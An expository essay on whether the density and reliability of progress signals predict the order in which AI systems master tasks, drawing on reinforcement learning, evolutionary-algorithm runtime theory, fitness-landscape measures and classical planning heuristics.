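# Forecasting the Order of AI Capabilities from the Density of Progress Signals

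## What is a progress signal, and what is it supposed to predict?

A progress signal is any observation during a task from which the learner can tell whether it is nearer to success. The classic illustration, from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), is a safe whose lock has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly must test about half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities on average, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time. Each dial takes about 50 tries, so the whole safe takes about 500.

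The clicks let each dial be solved separately, so the tries for each dial add up instead of multiplying. With k dials of N settings, blind search takes about Nᵏ/2 tries, and search by clicks takes about kN/2. If the safe clicked only once along the way, when the first five dials were all correct, opening it would take about ten billion tries. That one signal in the middle of the task would make the search easy for a computer, though still hopeless by hand.

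Simon's more general question was how complex things can arise in a reasonable time. He told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and joins those into larger ones, so he loses only a few parts' work when interrupted. Simon calculated that if there is a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. (This figure is rough because Simon counted five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine attempts in ten run to the full ten parts. An exact count gives about 2,000.) Simon argued that stable intermediate forms play the role of Hora's subassemblies in biological evolution, and that "cues signaling progress"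 play it in problem solving, where a solver can keep and build on a partial result that they recognise as progress.

Simon cautioned in a footnote that the safe example may exaggerate the savings, because it treats every combination as equally likely. Real problem solvers can usually narrow the search using feedback from what they try and previous experience with similar problems. These two sources of information correspond fairly well to the two main stages of training AI systems today.

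### Search, reinforcement learning and pretraining

Search, in AI, means generating candidate solutions and testing them. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he finished in 1960, Marvin Minsky pointed out that any problem with a reliable check is trivial in one sense, since a machine could test every possible answer. But this would take far too long, and Minsky put the full search of chess at some 10¹²⁰ move choices. To shorten the search, the searcher needs a score that ranks the failures and, Minsky stressed, a rule for which untried candidates resemble the better ones. With the safe, the rule is to turn one dial and leave the other nine. Being able to check a solution is therefore separate from being able to detect improvement, and a lock in good working order allows only the first.

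Reinforcement learning is a kind of search over ways of behaving. The learner has a policy, a rule for choosing its next action. For a language model, the policy is the network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The learner attempts the task and receives a reward, a number from a game's score, a program that runs tests, or a judge. The training algorithm then updates the policy so that the actions in well-rewarded attempts become more probable. The cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

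In one common version for language models, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the update depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the average across attempts. If seven of eight attempts earn 0 and one earns 1, the average is 0.125, and the update makes the successful attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all eight earn 0, every attempt matches the average, so the rewards don't change the policy. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that gives the right solution almost no probability may never produce it, and so may never receive the reward that would make it more probable.

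The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to produce a "base model". They then refine it in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In pretraining on text, the model predicts the next token, and the text supplies the right answer every time. This is about as dense as feedback can be, but it measures how well the model predicts what people wrote and doesn't directly measure whether a plan worked.

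Reinforcement learning on long tasks is at the other extreme. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks on which a model generates more than a million tokens and then passes or fails. Such a task yields less than one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per million tokens. The essay estimates that this is on the order of a millionth of the information pretraining provides per unit of computation.

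Pretraining gives a model a vast amount of what Simon calls previous experience, which makes the effect of progress signals harder to see. A model that has read many accounts of how people open a particular safe may be able to open it without the clicks that signal each correct dial setting.

### Four properties of feedback

Writing about AI often divides tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify". The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects that this "is like splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens". For forecasting, at least four properties need separate names:

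- Signal density is how many progress signals a typical attempt yields between start and finish.
- Signal fidelity is how reliably a better signal means that the attempt is closer to full success.
- Feedback cost is the time, money or computation needed to obtain one signal.
- Verifiability is how cheaply and reliably someone can check the finished result.

Everyday tasks combine these in almost any way.

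| Task | Signals on the way | Does a better signal mean closer? | Cost of one signal | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a sound combination lock | None | – | – | One tug |
| Opening Simon's defective safe | One click per dial | Always | Seconds | One tug |
| Leaving a hedge maze by walking towards a tower at the exit | At every step | Often not | Almost nothing | Immediate |
| Breeding a sweeter apple | One tasting per generation of trees | Usually | Years | One bite |
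| Finding a healthier diet | Daily weight | Loosely | A minute | Years |

The diet example is adapted from Jason Wei, who notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that diet is good for people would take years. In the apple example, by contrast, the signals are sparse in time but perfectly good, and a breeder with enough land can grow many trees at once. Money can buy such signals, which may be why a reader of *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over expensive-to-verify tasks much sooner than other hard-to-verify ones.

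In machine learning too, a task can be verifiable without giving signals of progress. Mathematics is a standard example of a verifiable subject, but *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes the usual reward as 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. A solution that goes wrong only in its last line therefore gets the same reward as gibberish. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats "reward density" as a separate design problem because a single score at the end doesn't show which steps helped. Wei's "verifier's law", which links the ease of training an AI on a task to how verifiable the task is, partly allows for this. One of its five conditions is that solutions be easy to rank by quality, and Wei notes that most benchmarks fail it because a solution is either correct or not. But that condition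 is about ranking proposed solutions, and none of the five requires signals during the attempt.

A dense signal that lacks fidelity can do harm. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trained a system that turns questions into database queries. One part of the system, the retriever, picks the database columns that a question needs. One version of the reward gave credit only for exactly the right set of columns, while another gave partial credit for sets that were nearly right. The all-or-nothing reward improved the retriever by 2.7 points. Partial credit improved it by only 0.8 and left the system as a whole 1.5 points below where it had started. The paper suggests that partial credit favoured selections that looked reasonable but were incomplete. A query that lacks one necessary column may be useless, so being nearly right was a poor predictor of success. The paper also suggests that the denser reward overwhelmed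 the training of the system's other part, which may also have contributed to the decline.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) reports a partly opposite result. It trained a language model on tasks that take many turns of interaction. A pass-or-fail reward left the model worse than no training in four runs out of five. A graded reward, spread evenly over the turns, improved it in four out of five, and the average score rose from about 0.52 to 0.56. A reward with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the advantage over pass-or-fail. The paper attributes the improvement to having any difference at all among attempts that would otherwise all have counted as failures. But concentrating the graded reward on particular turns reduced the average to 0.51, slightly below the untrained model. With five runs or fewer per condition and gaps of a few hundredths, the exact ranking deserves little weight.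 The results are still a reason not to treat density as a single number that is always better when higher.

There is a good reason why people run verifiability and density together, which is that a check on finished work can sometimes serve on unfinished work as well. Software is the main example. A program that passes 600 of its 1,000 tests is usually further along than one that passes 300, and the failures show where to look next. (The likeness to Simon's safe is imperfect, because repairing one fault in a program can cause another, while a dial once set stays set.)

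Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI systems that write their own tests and then spend very long stretches fixing whatever fails. The post compares software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas with the test tasks of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. It uses the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. The horizon seemed to be around 20 times longer on the easily checked tasks. This is one researcher's estimate, based partly on his own trials, and the two sets of tasks differ in more than the feedback they provide.

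The post also ranks three kinds of tasks. Tasks where the AI can check its own work as it goes are at the top, followed by tasks that a developer can check during training but the AI can't easily check itself, and then tasks that are hard for anyone to check. The drop from the first group to the second seemed much larger than the drop from the second to the third. If that impression holds up, signals the AI gets while it works matter more than a good check at the end. Some software offers few such signals even when the finished product is easy to test. Redwood Research says that programs that run across many machines at once, and programs built around difficult algorithms, are substantially harder to build through small repairs.

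### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that, among tasks that are similarly difficult for humans, AI systems trained by search and reinforcement learning master the ones with dense, faithful and easy-to-obtain progress signals earlier. Forecasters already use similar ideas. The 2026 post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common argument that an AI research intern is further off than progress in programming suggests, because good taste in research has "incredibly long feedback loops".

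Testing the hypothesis requires fixed quantities. Human difficulty can be the time a skilled person takes, and mastery can be the date when an AI system first succeeds in, say, half its attempts. Signals are harder to define because, once a machine has solved a task, it is easy to find some signal that it must have been following, and a hypothesis that permits this can never fail. So someone has to rate the signals before looking at the AI results, or compute them. One computed measure is the effective horizon, which is how far ahead a learner must search exhaustively before random continuations reveal the best next action.

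Matching tasks by human difficulty makes the claim stronger than it looks. People also rely on progress signals, so comparing tasks that take people equally long already removes much of the signals' effect. The claim is then that missing signals hinder machines more than they hinder people. There is some reason to believe this. A person can often work out what went wrong from a single failure, while a bare pass-or-fail reward discourages every choice in a failed attempt, including the good ones. But models now reason at length about their own mistakes while they work, and the more they learn from one failure, the weaker this reason gets.

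The best test is tasks that are easy to check at the end but give no feedback before then. AI should master these tasks early if verifiability is what matters, but well after tasks of the same human difficulty that give good feedback throughout if intermediate signals are what matter. Finding that AI masters both kinds equally early, across many tasks, would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. So would experiments in which researchers add accurate progress signals to a task that lacked them and the learner gets no faster.

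The predicted order could also arise for two other reasons. First, tasks with good feedback may be the ones people have written about most, in which case pretraining would explain why AI learns them early. If signals don't improve the forecast once the amount of relevant human text is held constant, the hypothesis is wrong about the mechanism. Second, companies may put most of their training effort where rewards are easy to construct. Signals would then still predict the order, but only while companies kept spending this way, and a forecaster would do better to track the spending.

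## When can a search tell that it is getting closer?

Simon's safe either clicks at every dial or not at all, while most tasks fall in between. Computer scientists have calculated how long a search takes in several of these intermediate cases. They describe a task as a search landscape, which consists of a set of candidate solutions, a score for each, and a rule for which candidates are neighbours. In their standard examples, the candidates are strings of n bits, such as 0110, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ.

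The simplest evolutionary algorithm for such landscapes is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, named for the one parent and one child in each step. It starts from a random string and has no information except the scores. At each step it copies the current string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as high. One bit flips per step on average, but occasionally several flip together, so any string can in principle turn into any other in one step.

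### Five landscapes

Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002), in *On the analysis of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm*, worked out how the running time grows with n on four of the five test functions below. In all five, the best string is the one made up entirely of ones. (An algorithm that began by guessing all ones would win at once. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to hide the best string by flipping a secret set of bits. This makes no difference to the (1+1) algorithm, which treats all bits alike.)

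On OneMax, the score is the number of ones. Suppose k zeros are left. The chance that a step flips one particular zero and leaves the other n − 1 bits alone is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Flipping any one of the k zeros improves the score, so an improvement takes at most en/k steps on average. Summing this over k from 1 to n gives en(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or roughly e·n·ln n. For 30 bits that is about 280 steps. *General Drift Analysis with Tail Bounds* (2013) shows that the true time is a little lower, by an amount proportional to n.

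On LeadingOnes, the score is the number of ones before the first zero, so 1101 scores 2. With i leading ones, an improvement must flip the next bit and leave those i unchanged. This has probability (1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁱ, so it takes between n and en steps on average. The search has to wait for only about half the bits. Those beyond the first zero have not yet affected the score, so they are still random, and about half are already ones when the search reaches them. The total is about 0.86n² steps. The exact formula in *Improved Fixed-Budget Results via Drift Analysis* (2020) gives 768 steps for 30 bits.

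Jump is OneMax with a gap just before the best string. With 30 bits and a gap of 3, a string with 27 ones scores 30, one with 28 scores 2, one with 29 scores 1, and the best string scores 33. The algorithm soon reaches 27 ones, which is a local optimum, and then rejects every string with 28 or 29. To cross the gap, it has to flip the three remaining zeros, and no other bits, in a single step. For a gap of k this takes about e·nᵏ steps, or 73,000 here, which is nearly all of the search's running time.

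On Needle, every string except the best one scores zero. The algorithm accepts equal scores, so it wanders across this plateau at random. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) cites an analysis by Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer that puts the expected time at about 1.58 × 2ⁿ steps, or 1.7 billion for 30 bits. Going through a list of all the strings until it reaches the best one would take only about 540 million steps on average. The algorithm is slower because it tests many strings more than once, and in over a third of its steps it flips no bits.

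In the deceptive landscape Trap, the score is the number of zeros in the string, except that the string of all ones scores highest. The algorithm almost always climbs to all zeros, and from there it can improve only by flipping every bit in one step, which has probability 1/nⁿ. No landscape can be much worse for this algorithm because, as Doerr explains, the chance of producing the best string in the next step is at least 1/nⁿ from any string.

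| Landscape | What the score rewards | Expected steps, roughly | With 30 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Every one | e·n·ln n | 280 |
| LeadingOnes | Ones in order from the left | 0.86n² | 770 |
| Jump, gap of 3 | Every one, until three are missing | e·n³ | 73,000 |
| Needle | Only the complete solution | 1.58 × 2ⁿ | 1.7 billion |
| Trap | Every zero, and the complete solution | Order of nⁿ | About 10⁴⁴ |

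The problems in the last column all have strings of the same length, about a billion possible strings, and the same effort to check whether a string is the best. They differ only in the guidance the search gets. String length matters much less than guidance. OneMax with 1,000 bits takes under 19,000 steps, about a quarter of what Jump takes with 30 bits.

OneMax and Trap have equally dense signals, but their search times differ by more than forty orders of magnitude because the signals in Trap lead away from the optimum. So a forecaster can't predict anything from signal density without also knowing something about fidelity, which is how reliably the signals point toward the goal.

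Jump shows another weakness of density as a measure. Its signals are plentiful on average, since with a gap of three bits the score guides the search through 27 of the 30. But each extra bit in the gap multiplies the time by about 30, and with a gap of six Jump takes about as long as Needle, so guidance on the first 24 bits saves this algorithm almost no time. The largest number of things that must come right together without any signal predicts the running time better than the average number of signals does.

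A searcher that could identify the 24 bits that were already right would need to try only the 64 possible settings of the other six. The (1+1) algorithm can't do this because it keeps no record of what it has tried.

### Easy for which algorithm?

Even a reliable signal at every step doesn't guarantee a quick search. *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Wegener, 2000) considers landscapes on which every string but the best has a better neighbour, so the search can never get stuck. The expected time is at most e·n times the number of score levels the search has to climb. LeadingOnes has only n levels, but on a "long path" landscape the number grows exponentially with n. The score rises at every step along a winding path to the best string, but the path is so long that the algorithm takes exponential time to follow it. This could be a problem for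 long tasks in general, since a learner may get reliable feedback at every step and still have too many steps to take.

A change of algorithm can also make a hard landscape easy. Wegener describes a proof, from joint work with Jansen, that crossover does this for Jump. The algorithm keeps a population of strings instead of one, and sometimes makes a child by taking each bit at random from one of two parents. Suppose both parents have 27 ones out of 30, with their zeros in different places. Wherever one parent has a zero, the other has a one, so the child has an even chance of getting each of those six bits right. It is all ones with probability 1/64, compared with about 1 in 73,000 for mutation. For any fixed gap size k, the time falls from about nᵏ to order n² log n. The saving depends on the population staying varied, because a child of two parents with the same zeros has those zeros too.

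Other algorithms cross such gaps too. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) reports that the compact genetic algorithm, which adjusts a probability for each bit instead of storing a population, can solve Jump much more efficiently than many classic evolutionary algorithms. Doerr notes that varying the mutation rate at random makes large leaps less rare, which lowers the worst case from nⁿ to about 2ⁿ times a power of n.

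Whether a task has poor signals depends on both the task and the learner. This complicates AI forecasting because the learners keep changing. A task that resembles Jump for one year's systems may resemble OneMax for the next year's.

### Measuring guidance

One way to make the idea of guidance precise is fitness-distance correlation, which Jones and Forrest proposed in 1995 in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*. ("Fitness" is the field's word for the score.) Take a set of candidates, record each one's score F and its distance D from the nearest best solution, and compute the ordinary correlation coefficient:

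r = Cov(F, D) / (σ_F × σ_D)

Here Cov is the covariance and σ_F and σ_D are the standard deviations. If scores always rise in proportion as the distance shrinks, r is −1. Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues give the cut-offs that Jones found by experiment in *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance*. A problem is easy if r is −0.15 or below, misleading if r is 0.15 or above, and difficult if r is in between.

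The whole calculation fits on a page if the strings have only four bits:

| Distance from 1111 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strings | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Score on OneMax | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score on Trap | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

On OneMax the score is always 4 minus the distance, so r = −1. On Trap the average distance is 2 and the average score is 37/16 (about 2.31). The covariance is 0.375 and the standard deviations are 1 for distance and 1.10 for score, so r is about +0.34. The sign of r classifies both problems correctly. With longer strings, r on Trap moves closer to +1 because the single best string has less weight among all the misleading ones.

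Jump shows how the measure can fail. With 30 bits and a gap of six, only about 174,000 of the billion strings lie in the gap. The score behaves exactly as it does on OneMax everywhere else, so r over the whole landscape is −0.99. This is an easy problem by Jones's cut-offs, yet the (1+1) algorithm needs more than a billion steps. The correlation averages over all the strings, and most of them are far from where the search gets stuck.

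*Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) gives a counterexample of the opposite kind, a problem that a genetic algorithm solves fairly easily even though the correlation is near zero. The algorithm used only single-point crossover, which cuts two strings at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Strings with fewer switches between 0 and 1 scored higher. For example, 000111 has one switch and scores higher than 010101, which has five, although both differ from 111111 in three bits (a Hamming distance of 3). An adjustment removed any visible relationship between score and Hamming distance.

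With 24 bits, all 200 runs found the best string, after testing 56,300 strings on average. Random search would need about 8 million. With 50 bits, only 41% of runs succeeded, but those runs tested about a billionth of the possible strings. Crossover can join two runs of ones into a longer run in one step, even if this changes a dozen bits, so Hamming distance was the wrong measure for this algorithm. When Altenberg instead measured distance by the number of crossovers needed, the correlation gave the right prediction.

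A different statistic, evolvability, also got this case right. It is the chance that a child scores higher than its parents, so it directly measures whether the search can find an improvement from its current position. Smith, Husbands and O'Shea, in *Characterising Fitness Landscapes Through Evolvability*, built a set of difficulty measures on the same idea by sampling the neighbours of solutions at each score level. But Altenberg measured evolvability during runs of the algorithm, so the measurements could explain why the search worked only after someone had run it, which limits their use for forecasting.

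A more basic problem with using fitness-distance correlation for forecasting is that computing it requires knowing the best solution, and a forecaster may not have one for a task that no AI has done. *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) uses the best solution in the sample instead. This works if the sample contains something close to the true best, but a sample from Trap with 30 bits almost certainly won't. The best string in the sample will have many zeros, other strings will score better the closer they are to it, and the correlation will look just like OneMax's.

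### No free lunch

A well-known theorem seems to rule out any general advantage from following scores. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that all algorithms that never test the same candidate twice, including blind guessing, perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. An algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems therefore does correspondingly worse on the rest.

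There are four two-bit strings. If each scores 0 or 1, there are 16 possible landscapes, and suppose all of them are equally likely. If a search tests 00 and the score is 1, eight landscapes remain. The neighbouring string 01 scores 1 in four of these and 0 in the other four, and the same is true of 10 and 11. The first result therefore doesn't help the search choose where to look next, and neither do later results.

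An algorithm that follows the score takes hundreds of steps on OneMax and about 10⁴⁴ on Trap. Working through a list of strings in random order takes about 540 million steps on either problem.

The theorem doesn't refute the hypothesis, because real tasks are not a random draw from all possible landscapes. On a typical landscape from that collection, neighbouring candidates have unrelated scores, and for 30-bit strings no description of the scores is much shorter than a list of a billion entries. In real tasks, small changes often have small effects. A soup with slightly less salt tastes nearly the same, so a cook who finds it a little too salty knows to use less. There are exceptions, and people create some of them on purpose, such as a good password, which is a Needle. The hypothesis is that AI masters these two kinds of task at different times, and an average over all landscapes has no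 bearing on that.

The theorem does rule out the stronger claim that some learning method could benefit from progress signals on every task. It also places the burden of proof on anyone who reports a good general method. Strauss and Balasubramanian suggest in *No Free Lunch* that a great many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they got around these theorems. Such an explanation would identify the structure in the tasks that the method exploits. For AI forecasting, it would give a reason to think that the signals in the tasks of interest are mostly faithful.

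### Can anyone predict difficulty in advance?

Forecasters probably cannot have a fast measure of search difficulty that works for every task. He, Reeves, Witt and Yao proved in 2007, in *A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization*, that no measure can predict difficulty on all functions, even approximately, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless certain widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false.

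Trap gives some idea of why. A landscape that simply counts zeros is as easy as OneMax, and Trap differs from it on only one string. With 30 bits, a measure that samples a million strings would include that string about once in a thousand attempts. Otherwise, it would have to give both landscapes the same rating.

A full description of the task doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a string's score is the number of ones in it, plus a large bonus if the string satisfies a certain logical formula. Suppose also that any solutions to the formula lie far from the string of all ones, which is easy to guarantee by adding conditions to the formula. The landscape is then OneMax if the formula has no solutions and a kind of Trap if it has any. So a quick way to rate the landscape would also be a quick way to find out whether the formula has a solution, and most computer scientists believe no such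 method exists.

These worst-case results show that any measure that takes little compute must fail on some tasks, but not necessarily on the ones people care about, so they don't rule out forecasting from feedback. Still, actual measures have had mixed success. *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions* (2012) reviews two decades of attempts and concludes that few features of a landscape are universally useful for separating hard problems from easy ones. It names isolation, where nothing around the best solution indicates its presence, as a feature that does make search hard.

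For some restricted classes of tasks, we can estimate how long a search will take without running it. Droste and colleagues proved that if the score is a weighted sum of the bits, the (1+1) algorithm takes at most order n log n steps, whatever the weights are. This holds even when the weights are so uneven that the search sometimes gives up several correct bits to gain a more valuable one. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) proves that no landscape with a single best string is faster for this algorithm than OneMax, which also takes order n log n steps. The search time for a weighted sum is therefore of that order whenever every bit affects the score. Within the Jump family, we can estimate the search time from the width of the gap.

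Such results have taken mathematicians a long time to produce, but that may be changing. *Agentic Algorithm Design* describes language models that propose evolutionary algorithms and prove bounds on their running times in Lean, a proof checker.

Real tasks seldom come with a formula for the score, so a forecaster would have to group them another way, such as by testing small cases. With 10 bits, OneMax takes about 60 steps and Needle about 1,600, so a few quick runs at different lengths would show which kind of growth to expect. The inference is sound only if the large task has the same structure as the small ones, because the small cases would not reveal a gap in the progress signal that appears only in longer tasks.

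## Which planning problems became easy, and did their structure predict it?

A researcher has worked out how large the gaps in the progress signal can get in 30 families of automated planning tasks, and competition results show which of those families planning programs could solve.

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of possible actions and a goal. A state is a list of facts, such as "the van is in Leeds". An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, an add list of facts it makes true, and a delete list of facts it makes false. Driving from Leeds to York requires the van to be in Leeds, adds "the van is in York" and deletes "the van is in Leeds". A planner is a program that must find a sequence of actions that makes every goal fact true. A domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of action, such as parcel delivery problems of any size.

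Checking a finished plan is easy, but the problem statement doesn't show whether a partial plan leads toward the goal. A planner therefore has to compute its own progress signal from the description. No efficient method is known for planning in general, which is PSPACE-complete and so at least as hard as solving the logical formulas in the previous section.

### Pretending that nothing can be undone

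The signal behind most of the progress between 1998 and 2004 comes from ignoring the delete lists. A van that drives from Leeds to York is then in both cities at once. The estimated distance to the goal, h⁺, is the number of actions in the shortest plan for this easier problem. It never exceeds the true distance, because any real plan also works when nothing gets deleted.

Suppose the van and parcel A are in Leeds, parcel B is in York, and the goal is to swap the parcels. The shortest plan has six actions. With deletes ignored, five are enough, because the van still counts as being in Leeds after it drives to York, so it doesn't need to drive back.

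| | Start | Load A | Drive to York | Unload A | Load B | Drive to Leeds | Unload B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions really left | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The estimate falls at every step except the first drive, so this problem has only a tiny plateau.

In another problem, a robot arm holds block C, and block B stands on block A. The goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The arm must put C down, lift B off A, put B on the table, pick up C and place it on B. With deletes ignored, the arm can put C on B at once and then move B as if its top were still free, which takes three actions. Along the real plan the estimate goes 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, so the correct first move raises it. The only other first move is to put C on B, which keeps the estimate at 3, but then the arm can only pick C up again. The starting position is therefore a local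 optimum, which planning researchers call a local minimum.

Taller stacks make this worse. To put a new block under a stack of n blocks, the arm has to take the whole stack apart, and the estimate rises as it does.

### How the planner FF searches

Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, describe the planner that outperformed every other fully automatic system at the 2000 planning competition. Even the shortest plan without deletes is hard to compute, so FF quickly builds a reasonably short one and counts its actions. It then uses a method called enforced hill-climbing:

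1. From the current state, examine all states one action away, then all those two actions away, and so on, until one has a strictly lower estimate.
2. Add the actions that lead there to the plan, and never reconsider them.
3. Repeat until the estimate is zero.

Each round lowers the estimate by at least one, so the number of rounds can't exceed the first estimate, but a single round can require a very large search. If 20 actions are possible in every state, looking two steps ahead means examining up to 400 states, and looking 12 steps ahead could mean examining 4 × 10¹⁵. The exit distance of a state is the number of steps to the nearest state that has the same estimate and from which a single action lowers it. It is 1 after the van loads parcel A, and 2 in the small block problem. If a domain has a fixed limit on this distance that holds for problems of every size, FF's running time grows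 only polynomially with problem size.

Because enforced hill-climbing never takes an action back, FF can also reach a dead end, a state from which no plan reaches the goal. FF detects and avoids a dead end if no plan exists even when deletes are ignored. But in the Mystery domain, vehicles burn fuel that they can't replace. With deletes ignored, fuel never runs out, so FF can still find a plan for a delivery long after it has become impossible. When enforced hill-climbing fails, FF starts again with a slower search that can backtrack.

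### Thirty domains

Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed the search landscape that h⁺ produces in 30 domains, including all those from the first four international planning competitions. Of these, 24 have no unrecognised dead ends. In 17 of those, the exit distance from local minima has a fixed limit, and 13 of the 17 have no local minima. In 12 of the 17, the exit distance from plateaus also has a fixed limit, so FF's search would take polynomial time if it had the exact value of h⁺.

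| Landscape | Domains | How FF did |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits for local minima and plateaus (12) | Logistics, Ferry, Gripper, Satellite, Zenotravel, Schedule, Tireworld, Movie, Simple-Tsp, Dining-Philosophers, and two versions of the lift domain Miconic | Excelled in 11 |
| Fixed limit for local minima only (5) | Towers of Hanoi, Grid, Fridge, Briefcaseworld, Blocksworld without an arm | Well, but large problems gave it more trouble |
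| No fixed limit for local minima (7) | Blocksworld with an arm, Depots, Driverlog, Pipesworld, PSR, Optical-Telegraph, Rovers | Struggled in all but Rovers |
| Unrecognised dead ends (6) | Mystery, Mprime, Freecell, Airport, Assembly, a lift domain with extra rules | Mixed |

The exception in the first row is Dining-Philosophers, where the proven limit is a constant 31 steps, far too many for an exhaustive search to be sure of covering. Towers of Hanoi has no local minima, and h⁺ is the number of discs not yet in their final place. h⁺ is a perfectly reliable signal, but with ten discs in the usual starting position it falls only ten times in 1,023 moves, and not until move 512.

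The classes describe the worst problems a domain can contain, and competition problems were often milder. In Airport, two planes that meet nose to nose on a taxiway create a dead end that h⁺ doesn't detect, because ignoring deletes lets one plane pass through the other. Real airports have standard routes that mostly prevent this, and FF did well on the competition's Airport problems, as it did on those in Assembly and Rovers.

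*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) allows a rough count, because it reports FF's results on 1,150 problems from past competitions. FF solved all 218 problems from six domains in the first row of the table, 219 of 282 from the third row, and 72 of 85 from the fourth. The class predicted to be easiest was easy, but FF did slightly better on domains with unrecognised dead ends (fourth row) than on those with deep local minima (third row). This isn't an independent test, since many of the problems came from the competitions that Hoffmann was trying to explain.

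Planners in the competitions increasingly used the same estimate. In 1998, one planner that used a version of it performed competitively with four others. In 2000, such planners far outperformed the rest. By 2004, 12 of the 13 systems that looked for any valid plan, however long, relied on it. Hoffmann reports that all planners in this family coped very easily with the simplest domains, such as Logistics, Ferry and Gripper.

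But people chose these domains, and planning seemed to become easy around 2000 partly because the early benchmarks suited the new signal. Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledge that they tested FF on eight common domains while designing it, including Logistics, Gripper and Grid, and that this biased the system towards them. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (Hoffmann and Edelkamp, 2005) also cites proofs that in most benchmark domains finding a plan takes polynomial time, while finding the shortest is NP-complete. The organisers of the 2004 competition modelled real applications, such as oil pipelines and power networks. Of the 20 domains in Hoffmann's study that predate the 2002 competition, 14 fall into the first two rows of the table, compared with three of the ten from the 2002 and 2004 competitions.

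Hoffmann's classification also came after the results, so it explained them but didn't forecast them. The proofs took a 138-page technical report. His first program for classifying domains automatically could show that Movie had no local minima, but in Logistics it could do this only for a single parcel in a city with two locations. *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (2011) describes a later tool that extracts informative features of the landscape without running a search, but calls it "not yet an 'automatic Hoffmann'". The main weakness of this approach for a forecaster is that the structure could have been found in advance, but only with a great deal of work by an expert.

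### One goal at a time

The number of goals not yet achieved is a much cruder signal. Hoffmann noticed that exit distances under this count also have a fixed limit in all 12 of the easiest domains, and in almost none of the other 18. He considers the match a coincidence, and the limits are much higher than those for h⁺. In Logistics, a planner may have to look 12 steps ahead to achieve one more goal, compared with only two under h⁺. Still, the match suggests that these domains are easy partly because a planner never has to look far ahead to find visible progress.

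Counting goals helps only if a planner can keep the ones it has achieved. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serialisable if the solver can achieve them in some order without undoing an earlier one. No natural set of subgoals for Rubik's Cube is serialisable, because placing the last pieces generally means disturbing the first.

Korf measured how badly progress signals fail on the 2×2×2 cube. For each of the 3,674,160 positions, he computed the true distance to the solution, which averages 8.76 moves and never exceeds 11. He tried four natural scores, such as the number of pieces in the right place and orientation. For nearly every value of every score, the average distance was within 10% of 8.76. The main exception was the positions that looked closest to solved, which were further from the solution than average.

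His remedy was to search for macros, sequences of moves that disturb the finished pieces, then restore them and place one more. With macros, the solver can again fix pieces one at a time. This reduces the search in the same way as the clicks in Simon's safe, because the number of macros needed is a sum over the subgoals, while the number of positions is a product. Finding all the macros takes about as long as solving one cube without them.

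Whether subgoals are serialisable can also depend on how they are described. Korf points out that block-stacking problems that defeated early planners become straightforward with one extra subgoal, which is to have the bottom block of the stack on the table. The solver can then build from the bottom up.

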